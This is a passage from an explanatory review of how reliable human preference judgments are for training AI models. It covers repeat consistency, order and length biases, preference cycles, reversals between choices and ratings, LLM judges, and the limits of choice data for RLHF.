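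Ignoring ties, we would expect someone who makes her usual choice 80% of the time to repeat 68% of her choices, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Lapses of attention could produce the same rate. In Liu and colleagues' model of annotation, a person either judges a pair carefully or picks at random. If her careful judgments never changed, someone who was careful 60% of the time would also repeat 68% of her choices. We therefore can't tell from the repeat rate alone whether a person's preferences vary or her attention lapses.

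In *PARIKSHA*, a test of 30 language models in ten Indian languages, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) report a much higher figure. They repeated 10% of the pairs with the responses in the opposite order, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. But each verdict was normally the majority choice of three annotators, which is more stable than one person's choice. If each annotator picked the usual winner 86% of the time, two majority verdicts would match about 90% of the time, while two individual choices would match only 76% of the time. The models also differed widely in their command of the languages, so many of the pairs were probably easy to judge.

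Other retests measure similarity judgements or ratings rather than choices of the better response. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* were very consistent when judging how similar two responses were. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a single annotator rated a set of images again after six months. The weighted kappa between her old and new scores was 0.54, and most of the changes were to a neighbouring score.

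There is therefore little evidence on how stable one person's choices between AI responses are. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice. Collecting repeat judgments would not be expensive. Repeating 5% of the pairs in a set of 100,000 would give 5,000 retests, over 60 times as many as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

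Averages over many choices can be stable even when single choices are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests ways of placing advertisements in AI responses, allowed ties and repeatedly split its data into random halves. It estimated preferences between placements separately from each half and found a reliability of 0.966 to 0.975. This is good evidence about which placements people prefer overall, but a reward model usually learns from pairs that only one or a few people have judged.

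### Position, interface, fatigue and length

The position of a response seems to have little effect on most people's choices. De Langis and colleagues found no significant preference for either side, nor did Watts and colleagues. But in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people were more impressed by what they read last.

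The annotators' separate helpfulness scores favoured the second response by almost the same margin, 39.3% to 33.9%. This could reflect a real difference in quality, but the annotators scored both responses as part of the same task, so reading order could have affected the scores too. Some individuals may have stronger habits, such as the art expert in Zhao and colleagues' study who chose the painting labelled A 70% of the time. Shuffling the order prevents such habits from favouring one model, but it doesn't correct the affected labels.

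The effect of the interface is harder to isolate. Gooding and colleagues worked with six trained annotators who had spent at least six months judging summaries. The annotators picked the best of five summaries on their familiar interface, with an average kappa of 0.59. The researchers then worked with them to design a new interface that was easier to read and could highlight every occurrence of a chosen word in the article and the summaries. Average kappa fell to 0.46 on the new interface.

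Kappa may have fallen because the task was harder and the interface unfamiliar, rather than because the new interface was worse. Annotators now chose and ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked. Kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused part of the fall. The experiment also shows why opinions of an interface are a poor guide to its usefulness, since all six annotators called the highlighting useful but one never used it.

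De Langis and colleagues tracked how people read with an interface that blurred the text until the reader moved the mouse over it. Annotators went back to a response or the prompt in 54% of trials, and they returned to the response they eventually chose more often than to the one they rejected (38% and 25%). People who disagreed with each other had switched between the responses more often and read more slowly. This behaviour could help developers find uncertain labels without asking anyone to judge a pair twice. The interface may itself have affected agreement, since some people who tried it complained that it slowed them down.

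Annotators also skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially in the response they rejected. Reading less was not associated with more disagreement, but this is only weak evidence that skipping is harmless, because two people who both stop early can agree and still both miss an error in the last paragraph.

People tend to choose longer responses, even though they often don't finish reading them. In Watts and colleagues' data, this tendency grew with the difference in length, up to a difference of about 100 words. GPT-4, which judged the same pairs, picked the longer response about 60% of the time when the difference was 40 to 100 words, and people picked it slightly more often. Some of this preference may be justified, because a longer response can contain more useful information. To measure the length bias alone, researchers would need pairs that differ in length but not in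 content.

There is little evidence about how fatigue affects people's choices between AI responses, though researchers often blame it for bad labels. Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion as a cause of poor annotation, and Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) mention fatigue in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, but neither paper measures it. A developer could measure its effect by repeating some early pairs at the end of a session and others after a rest, then comparing how often people change their choices.

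### Cycles

Amos Tversky showed in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that one person's choices can repeatedly form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. He offered students pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five. The prizes fell in steps from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning, shown as a shaded part of a circle, rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Some students chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the difference in chances was hard to see, but chose the better chance when comparing the first and last gambles, where the difference was obvious.

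Tversky had selected these students because they showed signs of the pattern in an earlier session, so the experiment shows that stable cycles exist but not how common they are. Choices between AI responses could form cycles in the same way. For example, five answers about stale bread might each be noticeably warmer in tone but slightly less accurate than the one before. An annotator might choose the warmer of any two adjacent answers, but choose the first over the fifth because the fifth is plainly wrong.

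Random error also produces cycles. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, A beats B and B beats C 76% of the time each, and A beats C 91% of the time. The chance that three independent choices form a cycle is then

0.76 × 0.76 × 0.09 + 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.91 = about 10%

If all three responses are equally good, it is 25%. A few cycles in a dataset therefore don't show that anyone has cyclic preferences.

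The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under Bradley-Terry, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is exactly as likely as its reverse, whatever the qualities of the three responses. (The two terms in the calculation above differ only by rounding.) If annotators produce one cycle much more often than the other, random error around a single score for each response cannot explain it.

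There is no reliable estimate of how often people's choices between AI responses form cycles, largely because cycles can't be detected in most datasets. Detecting one takes at least three responses to the same prompt and a choice between every two of them, while a typical training set has one pair per prompt. Carterette and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the relevant triples broke the expected order when people judged search results. That is encouraging, but judging whether a page is relevant to a search is a narrower task than judging which of two long answers is better, so it may leave less room for cycles like Tversky's, which require a trade-off between at least two qualities.

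### Answers without a settled preference

An annotator may have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. Ghafouri and colleagues connect this possibility to survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Psychologists later argued that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind.

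Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets. In PRISM, where people scored AI responses, the researchers found 683 cases in which one person had scored two closely matched exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these cases (20%). The 20% figure overstates the inconsistency, because the responses were essentially identical in only 65 of the 136 cases. In the other 71, people may have given different scores because the responses differed.

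In 44 cases, the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The researchers classified 25 of these as showing no real preference, mostly because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These labels rest on the researchers' reading of each case, since they could not tell from the scores alone whether someone had no preference or wasn't paying attention.

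In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various requests. On pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers then tested whether inconsistency affects the majority verdict. They proceeded in four steps:

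1. They sorted the requests by type of harm, such as privacy or self-harm.
2. For each person and type, they divided the variance of her scores within that type by the variance expected from a random selection of her scores. A high ratio counted as inconsistent.
3. They repeatedly drew panels of five people, either from everyone or from only the more consistent half.
4. They counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

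Removing the less consistent half of the annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The remaining half gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so the verdicts became stricter.

It is less clear that the filter removed noise, because the ratio doesn't measure whether a person repeats her answers. Someone who considers one privacy question harmless and another dangerous will have a higher ratio than someone who scores all privacy questions alike, even if the first person would give the same scores next month. The filter could have removed people who drew finer distinctions, or people with settled but more permissive views. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half also changed the verdict on 11 requests, compared with 17 for the more consistent half, so some verdicts change just because different people are voting.

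All these results come from ratings. They show that human judgments can be unstable, especially on questions of value, but they don't show whether choices would have been more or less stable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task than answering an abstract question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

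### Noise or different values?

Asking people to judge the same pairs again can separate noise from real differences in preference. If two annotators agree on 60% of pairs and each repeats only 60% of her own choices, noise could explain all of the disagreement, and more labels would help. If each repeats every choice, their preferences are stable and conflict on 40% of pairs, so more labels would only show more precisely how opinions are split.

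A researcher who knows how often people agree with each other and how often they repeat their own choices can estimate how much disagreement comes from noise and how much from differing preferences. Suppose each person repeats 68% of her choices, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and two people agree on 63%, as in Bai and colleagues' data. If every pair is equally hard, two people will agree 68% of the time when they lean towards the same response and 32% of the time when they lean towards different ones. An overall rate of 63% means that they lean in different directions on about 14% of pairs, so noise would account for most of the disagreement. This calculation only illustrates the method, because the two figures come from different people judging different material. An actual estimate would need both measurements on the same pairs.

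Some disagreement arises because one question covers several values. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed on 62% of pairs when they gave one overall preference, but on 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety when they judged the two separately. A single choice makes each person decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and people may decide differently even if they see the same strengths and weaknesses. The separate questions may also have been easier to understand, which would reduce noise.

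Agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers rose to 95% after discussion, which suggests that they had often missed something a colleague could point out. Researchers on one project probably want similar things from a summary. People with different values would have less reason to change their minds, although they might still give way to a confident colleague.

Methods for cleaning preference data often treat all disagreement as error. Huang and colleagues, for example, assume that each pair has a hidden true preference. Their method first estimates the true answers from everyone's votes, then estimates how reliably each annotator gives those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. During training, pairs on which reliable annotators agree get more weight, but a pair that splits annotators evenly still gets at least half the maximum weight.

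This method works well if annotators want the same thing and differ in how often they make mistakes. But if a minority consistently prefers short answers, the method will rate those annotators as unreliable and give their votes less influence. Huang and colleagues say they don't mean to impose a single correct answer, but their calculation treats a consistent annotator with unusual tastes the same way as a careless one.

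Liu and colleagues assume that preference data usually has no true label because people may legitimately differ. They propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves instead of comparing them with an expert. Someone with unusual but stable preferences would pass this check, but so would someone who always picks the longer response. A developer who used both checks could distinguish people who contradict themselves from people who consistently disagree with the majority, and ask the second group for their reasons.

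## Do choices and scores express the same preference?

An annotator could always choose response A over response B but always score B above A, and a retest in either format alone would not reveal the conflict. Developers usually assume this doesn't happen. They treat choices and scores as measurements of the same latent quality, in which case the format may affect how noisy the labels are but not which response ranks higher. Similarly, in utility theory, anyone who prefers one bet to another should also put a higher price on it.

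Psychologists have shown that choices and scores can express different preferences, in predictable ways, for bets, job candidates and consumer goods. It is harder to tell how often this happens with AI responses, because ties and ordinary noise also make choices and scores disagree.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, constructed pairs of bets like this one:

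| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

In their first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Across six pairs, the answers combined as follows:

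| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they later priced the long shot higher 83% of the time, but when they chose the long shot, they later priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time.

Random error cannot produce such a lopsided pattern. Suppose each student has one true preference, which favours the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes makes mistakes in either task. The four percentages then imply that p × (1 − p) is 0.29. But p × (1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

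Carelessness is an unlikely explanation too. In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered each question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the third. Eleven still made the predicted reversal at least once. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after learning how someone could exploit them. That person could sell them the long shot at the high price they had set, swap it for the safe bet they preferred, buy the safe bet back at the lower price they had set, and keep the difference. The other two refused to change any answers.

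Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but don't lower it enough. This hardly matters for a 99% chance of $4, which needs almost no adjustment, but it leaves the price of a 33% chance of $16 much too high. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. One student said his valuation of the long shot "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

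The second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this account. People used different features of the same bets when pricing them and when choosing between them. The size of the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's was correlated with which bet people priced higher (0.55) but not with which they chose (−0.03). The difference between the possible losses was strongly correlated with choices (0.82) but not with prices.

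Ghafouri and colleagues cite this experiment as a case where people choose one option but rate the other higher on a numerical scale. But the numbers were prices, and Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that ratings of attractiveness, like choices, depend mainly on the probabilities. The experiment shows that the form of an answer can change which features influence it, but not that scores from 1 to 7 would conflict with choices.

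### The most important attribute counts for more in a choice

People also give more weight to the attribute they consider most important when they choose than when they work out a value. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012, first published in 1988), proposed this as a general principle. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describe one of their examples, about two candidates for a job as a production engineer:

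| Candidate | Technical score | Human relations score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 76 |
| B | 78 | 91 |

Most people who had to choose picked A, who is better at the technical side of the job. Other people saw the same table of scores with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the candidates equally attractive. Their answers typically implied a preference for B. For example, if A's technical score is missing and someone fills in 90, that person thinks A would need a 90 to match B. A's real score is 86, so the answer implies a preference for B.

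A chooser can simply pick whoever is better at what matters most. Someone filling in a number has to decide how many points of technical skill a point of human relations is worth, which draws attention to B's large lead in human relations. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993), rating-scale judgments fell between choices and filled-in numbers. We should therefore expect scores to give the most important attribute somewhat less weight than choices do, but more than filled-in numbers do.

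Hsee and colleagues also describe a 1997 experiment in which Stephen Nowlis and Itamar Simonson showed people several products together and asked some to choose one and others to rate how likely they were to buy each. Choosers favoured cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, while raters favoured better ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. Both groups saw the products side by side, so the difference must have come from the form of the answer.

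If AI responses work the same way, an annotator who cares most about accuracy but also likes a friendly tone might choose the correct answer about stale bread and still give the warm, wrong one a higher score. An annotator who cares most about tone would favor the warm answer more strongly when choosing than when scoring. The extra weight that choosing gives to an annotator's top priority helps a developer only if the developer shares that priority.

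### What a second item makes easier to judge

Switching from scores to choices usually changes both the form of the answer and the number of items a person sees at once. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, isolated the effect of the number of items by keeping the form of the answer the same. He asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY and to say what salary they would pay. Some students saw two candidates, and others saw only one of them.

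| Candidate | KY programs written | Grade average, out of 5 | Average salary, seen together | Average salary, seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| High grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

When students saw both candidates, the experienced one's lead was small enough to be due to chance, but the change between the two conditions was too large to be due to chance.

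Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade average, but most had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. Students who saw only one candidate therefore relied on grades, while those who saw both could tell that one had written seven times as many programs as the other, so they gave experience more weight.

He tested this explanation with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All 202 participants learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Half of the groups also learned that most players on the market had ratings between 0.002% and 0.012%. The table gives the average price people would pay.

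| Information about distortion | Items seen | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Both | $228 | $204 |
| | One | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, plus the usual range | Both | $222 | $186 |
| | One | $222 | $177 |

When people weren't told the range of distortion values, those who saw both players preferred the better-sounding one, while those who saw only one player valued the larger one more. Giving people the range eliminated this reversal, because they could then tell whether a player's distortion was high or low without seeing the other player.

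Hsee and colleagues found a similar effect on ratings. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew only that higher scores were better gave an average of 5.1 to an applicant who had scored 1,100 and 5.8 to one who had scored 1,400. Those who knew that 1,100 and 1,400 were the worst and best possible scores gave averages of 3.0 and 8.3. Raters may fail to distinguish two items because they lack a reference point, even when they care about the difference. A detailed mark scheme provides a reference point, which may be another reason examiners gained so little from comparing essays.

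A second item makes some attributes easier to judge, but it can also make others count for less. In a 1992 study reviewed by Hsee and colleagues, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Sally White asked people to imagine settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave them $500 each. When people compared the two, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal one a higher rating. People could easily see that the first settlement was unfair without seeing the other, but they needed both to notice that it gave them $100 more.

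Bazerman later explained this result differently, suggesting that people follow what they want when they judge one option and what they think they should want when they compare options. Hsee and colleagues accept that this may play a part in disputes about fairness, but it would not explain why information about the range of distortion removed the reversal for CD players.

The effect is probably smaller for annotators who rate many responses than it was in these experiments. People in Hsee's separate conditions never saw the other option, but an annotator who rates several answers to the same question will remember the earlier ones and may compare them without being told to. Hsee and colleagues regard joint and separate judgment as two ends of a continuum for this reason.

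### How much of the disagreement about AI responses is real?

Bansal and colleagues provide the main direct evidence on AI responses, though from models that are now old. Alpaca-7B, a small language model released in 2023, wrote the responses. The researchers hired 26 online workers, of whom 13 rated single responses and the other 13 chose between pairs. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three of them. The results for 500 pairs were as follows:

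| | Chose response 1 | Chose response 2 | Called them equal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored response 1 higher | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% | 29.1% |
| Scored response 2 higher | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
| Gave the same score | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% | 40.8% |
| Total | 32.0% | 37.1% | 30.9% | 100% |

People's choices and scores disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. (This figure comes from the paper's tables, which give 58% for an AI judge. The paper's text swaps the two.) Three quarters of that disagreement, or 45.0% of all pairs, came from pairs that tied in one format and had a winner in the other. The formats produced opposite winners on only 14.2% of pairs.

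Some of the mismatch in ties was unavoidable. If 40.8% of pairs tie in one format and 30.9% in the other, the formats must disagree on at least 9.9% of pairs. The design encouraged fewer ties in choices than in scores. The button for calling two responses equal was marked "Use Sparingly", while raters had only seven scores and mostly used the top three. To measure agreement among workers, the researchers rounded the average of three scores to a whole number. If they did so here too, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have become 5, creating a tie.

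Pairs that tied in one format were only slightly more likely to tie in the other, although the same pairs should tend to tie in both if ties mark equal quality. In direct comparisons, workers declared a tie in 33% of the pairs with equal scores and 30% of the pairs with different scores. If ties in the two formats had been unrelated, 12.6% of pairs would have tied in both, and 13.3% did. Cohen's kappa for the whole table is only about 0.11.

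The opposite winners could also come from noise. Both formats picked a winner on 41.5% of pairs, and on about a third of those they picked different winners. We would expect this rate if each format identified the better response 78% of the time and made its errors independently, even if nobody's preference changed. An accuracy of 78% is not especially high for a label that combines three workers' answers, but agreement figures from other studies of AI responses suggest it is realistic.

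The researchers measured agreement among workers by comparing one worker's choice with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Choices and ratings matched in 40.6% of cases, and only one of them was "equal" in another 45.0%, so the same rule gives 63.1%. Choices therefore matched ratings about as well as they matched other workers' choices.

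However, the combined answer of three workers should vary less than one worker's answer. If every pair had a winner and were equally hard, a 62.7% match between one worker and a majority of three would imply that two such majorities match about 68% of the time. Agreement between the two formats is roughly five points lower. Noisier scores could explain the gap, as could differences between the two groups of workers or a small real effect of format.

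Bansal and colleagues found that choices and scores disagreed more when the responses were close. Among pairs with different scores, the average gap was 1.58 points when annotators chose the higher-scored response and 1.28 when they chose the lower-scored one. They suggest that when responses are close, annotators decide by focusing on a particular quality, such as accuracy or coherence, and that the format affects which one. But random errors would also cause more disagreement on close pairs than on clear ones.

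The best evidence for a real effect comes from workers' explanations, which the researchers collected for 50 pairs. In one pair, the instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people that used the word "peeling" and followed a long list of rules. Neither response contained a blank. Two of the three workers who compared the responses chose the second, a rambling story about sharing an orange, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". Workers who rated each response on its own gave the first 4, 4 and 5 and the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the second broke more of the rules. It looks as though raters checked each response against the instructions, while choosers compared the two responses with each other.

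A few selected examples cannot show how common this is or which way it usually goes. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters favouring dense responses and choosers favouring accurate ones. Lichtenstein and Slovic could rule out noise because they had predicted which bet would gain from pricing. The table above cannot show whether reversals tend to go in one direction, because the labels "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary. Researchers could test this by first identifying, for example, the more accurate and the more entertaining response in each pair, then checking whether most reversals go the same way. Length does not seem to explain the reversals, because chosen and rejected responses both averaged about 49.5 words and longer responses did not receive higher scores.

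Bansal and colleagues also had workers score two responses side by side. The orderings from these scores disagreed with those from separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs, almost as often as choices did. Seeing both responses may therefore matter more than whether workers score or choose. Alternatively, any two rounds of labels from these workers might disagree that often. Repeating the original rating task would test this.

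The earlier experiments with gestures and GCSE essays suggest that people usually favour the same things in both formats once many judgments are pooled. In Song and colleagues' study, however, the translators' choices and error marks did not always distinguish the same systems.

### Why models trained on choices looked better when people chose

Small differences between formats could still matter after training, because a developer selects strongly for whatever the reward model has learned. Bansal and colleagues tested this in four steps:

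1. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged Alpaca's responses in both formats, giving 24,600 ratings and 46,500 choices.
2. The researchers trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the choices.
3. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 responses and each reward model picked its favourite.
4. People judged these favourites against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, once by choosing and once by scoring. A tie counted as half a win.

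When people chose, an ordinary Alpaca response beat DaVinci-003 33.9% of the time. The reward models improved on Alpaca's win rate by the following amounts:

| Reward model trained on | Gain when people chose | Gain when people scored |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The model trained on choices was 5.9 points ahead of the one trained on ratings when people chose between responses, and 0.7 points behind when they scored them. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. The 5.9-point difference is less likely to be chance, but that can't be ruled out. The advantage of training on choices largely disappeared when people scored the responses, but the scores don't show that training on ratings was better.

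A plausible explanation is that a reward model learns any feature that sways judgments in the format it was trained on, including features that matter only in that format. If lively responses tend to win comparisons without earning higher scores, a reward model trained on choices will learn to pick lively responses. The same liveliness will sway people who compare those responses with DaVinci-003's, but not people who score them alone.

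Ties may also have reduced the gain in the scoring test, because they move every win rate towards 50% and scores tied more often than choices in the earlier data. But ties should also have reduced the gain from training on ratings, and that gain barely changed.

The researchers repeated the test with a different kind of reward model and with GPT-3.5 as the final judge. Training on choices won by 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 chose between responses, and training on ratings won by 47.7% to 42.0% when it scored them. The pattern remained when they converted the ratings to choices before training, so the difference between the two training formulas does not explain it. Unlike the human test, these tests are partly circular because GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the final judgments. If the human result holds up, people and GPT-3.5 must share some of the habits that affect choices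 but not scores.

A developer who uses choices for both training and evaluation would not notice such habits. The reward model would learn to favor them and they would raise the chatbot's evaluation results, so the chatbot would seem to improve more than if people scored its responses.

### Language models as judges

Language models now do much of this judging, and the format affects them too. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two responses four open-weight models preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges chose between responses and 9% when they scored them. Scores may have flipped less partly because they were coarse, since a judge that gives nearly every response the same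 score would also rarely change its preference. In a separate test with pairs that followed their formatting instructions equally well, where a tie was the right answer, the judges gave 85% to 93% of pairs identical scores but called only 2% to 7% of them ties when choosing. Another test counts against that explanation, because when one response broke some of the instructions but sounded more assertive, scores still identified the better response about as often as before. Choices became much less accurate, especially when the response broke only one or two instructions. People may be swayed more or less than language models are.

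### Which format is closer to what users need?

When choices and scores conflict, comparison may have revealed something the scores missed. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one serving of ice cream at a time valued 7 ounces in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one. They also judged a set of 24 intact dishes more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken pieces. Both preferences reversed when people saw the options together. The separate judgments of the dishes are hard to defend, since the larger set contains everything in the smaller one.

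A second AI response can expose a mistake in the same way. An annotator who reads only that a fridge keeps bread soft for days may have no reason to doubt it. If the response beside it says that refrigeration makes bread go stale faster, she knows that at least one response is wrong and can look it up.

Comparison may instead have exaggerated a difference that would not matter to anyone who saw only one response. Hsee and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between two pairs of loudspeakers, one ugly and the other slightly worse in sound. In the shop she can hear the difference and buys the ugly pair. At home she has nothing to compare the sound with, but she sees the speakers every day. Most chatbot users are like the buyer at home, because they usually see one answer. A slightly more polished layout could win most comparisons without making any of those users happier.

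Hsee and colleagues limit this argument to decisions whose main purpose is a good experience. A user who reads only the wrong answer about bread may be satisfied with it, but her bread will still go stale. Differences in accuracy, safety and whether code works can matter a great deal even if the user never notices them, so the extra sensitivity of comparison is worth having. For tone and layout, where the user's experience matters most, ratings from people who have seen only one response are probably the better guide.

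A developer cannot choose which differences a comparison will magnify. Hsee and colleagues quote the education researcher Herbert Marsh on experiments in which students gave higher ratings to slick lecturers who said little than to dull ones who covered the material in depth. Marsh predicted that students who compared the lecturers would give more weight to content, because they can judge one speaker's delivery without a comparison but have no standard for how much a lecture should cover. Tripathi and colleagues found almost the reverse in language models, where comparison gave style more influence.

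Hsee's explanation may fit both cases. A judge can check whether a single response follows explicit formatting rules, so seeing a second response adds little. A confident tone, however, may stand out only beside a flatter one. Comparison would then give more weight to qualities that are hard to judge alone, which will be matters of substance in some tasks and style in others.

A developer could test whether comparison picks up differences that matter by showing single responses to separate groups of users, then measuring how satisfied they are and what happens next, such as whether they store their bread correctly or get their code to run. Comparison has picked up such differences if annotators' earlier choices predict these results better than their scores do.

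## What do choices leave out, and can the two formats be combined?

When an annotator picks one of two answers about stale bread, her choice doesn't show whether either answer is good, how much better the winner is, or how the winner compares with an answer to a question about tax. Ratings can supply some of this information, and so can several formats between a plain choice and a full score.

### No zero point

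A pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones can produce the same choices. Rewards fitted to choices therefore have no fixed zero, so a developer can't tell from a single reward whether a response is good or bad. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both ratings and choices. The models trained on ratings typically gave outputs between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful). Their best model finished its training on choices, and its outputs on a standard test ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. A number in that range means little without the outputs for other responses to the same prompt.

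A developer can pick the best of ten responses without a zero point, but needs one to remove bad examples from a training set or to stop a chatbot from answering when all ten responses are wrong.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a zero point either. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt never changes which chatbot has the highest total reward, because every chatbot answers that prompt and gains the same amount. But multiplying the rewards for one prompt by 10 makes that prompt count for more. Reinforcement learning therefore needs rewards in the same unit across prompts, and choices don't supply that unit.

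### Strength across prompts

Suppose chatbot A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while chatbot B is slightly better worded on two others. Annotators who compare the responses prompt by prompt give B two wins and A one. In Whitfill and Slocum's version of this example, avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2, so A is far better overall.

They prove that no training method can solve this problem with choices alone. Imagine two developers who would make the same choice on every prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Their datasets are identical, so any method must give both the same chatbot, even if they want different ones. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because the datasets would still be identical.

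The Bradley-Terry model infers distances between responses from how often people choose each one, but these distances may not reflect how much better one response is. An answer with an obvious spelling mistake and an answer with dangerous medical advice may both lose to corrected copies almost every time, although the dangerous advice is a much more serious problem.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a related failure. In its example, a chatbot can't tell certain prompts apart and so must use the same approach for all of them. The table adds numbers to this example. An approach gets two ranking points for coming first on a prompt and one for coming second.

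| Approach | Value on prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The careful approach has the highest total value but never comes first. Ordinary RLHF in effect selects by ranking points, so it would choose the direct approach. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that even with unlimited, error-free choices, every method that uses only choices does badly in some cases, and that the worst case gets worse as the number of approaches grows.

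They think this helps to explain why RLHF has done little to improve reasoning. A chatbot that stops to check and correct its work is more reliable on hard problems but tedious on easy ones, so it may lose many individual comparisons. They tested this with 50 maths and reasoning questions, choosing two correct answers to each, only one of which included such backtracking. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, judged the pairs and preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. The test doesn't show how often people would do the same.

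### Strength across people

Choices can also hide how much a response matters to different people. Suppose 100 people ask how to keep bread fresh. Response A is a cheerful list of tips. Response B is duller but explains how to avoid mould, which 30 of them need to know because they are allergic to it. Out of 10, the responses are worth the following:

| Response | To 70 people | To 30 people | Average |
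|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 5.2 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 6.9 |

If everyone chooses the response worth more to them, A wins 70 to 30, although B is worth more on average.

Inconsistent choices can reduce this problem, because people waver more when they care less. If the 70 pick A only 62% of the time and the 30 pick B 98% of the time, as Bradley-Terry could predict, B wins 56% of all choices. If people are more consistent and the rates rise to 73% and nearly 100%, A wins 51%, and a reward model fitted to those choices would put A slightly ahead. As with Thurstone's law, choices show less about the strength of preferences when they are more consistent.

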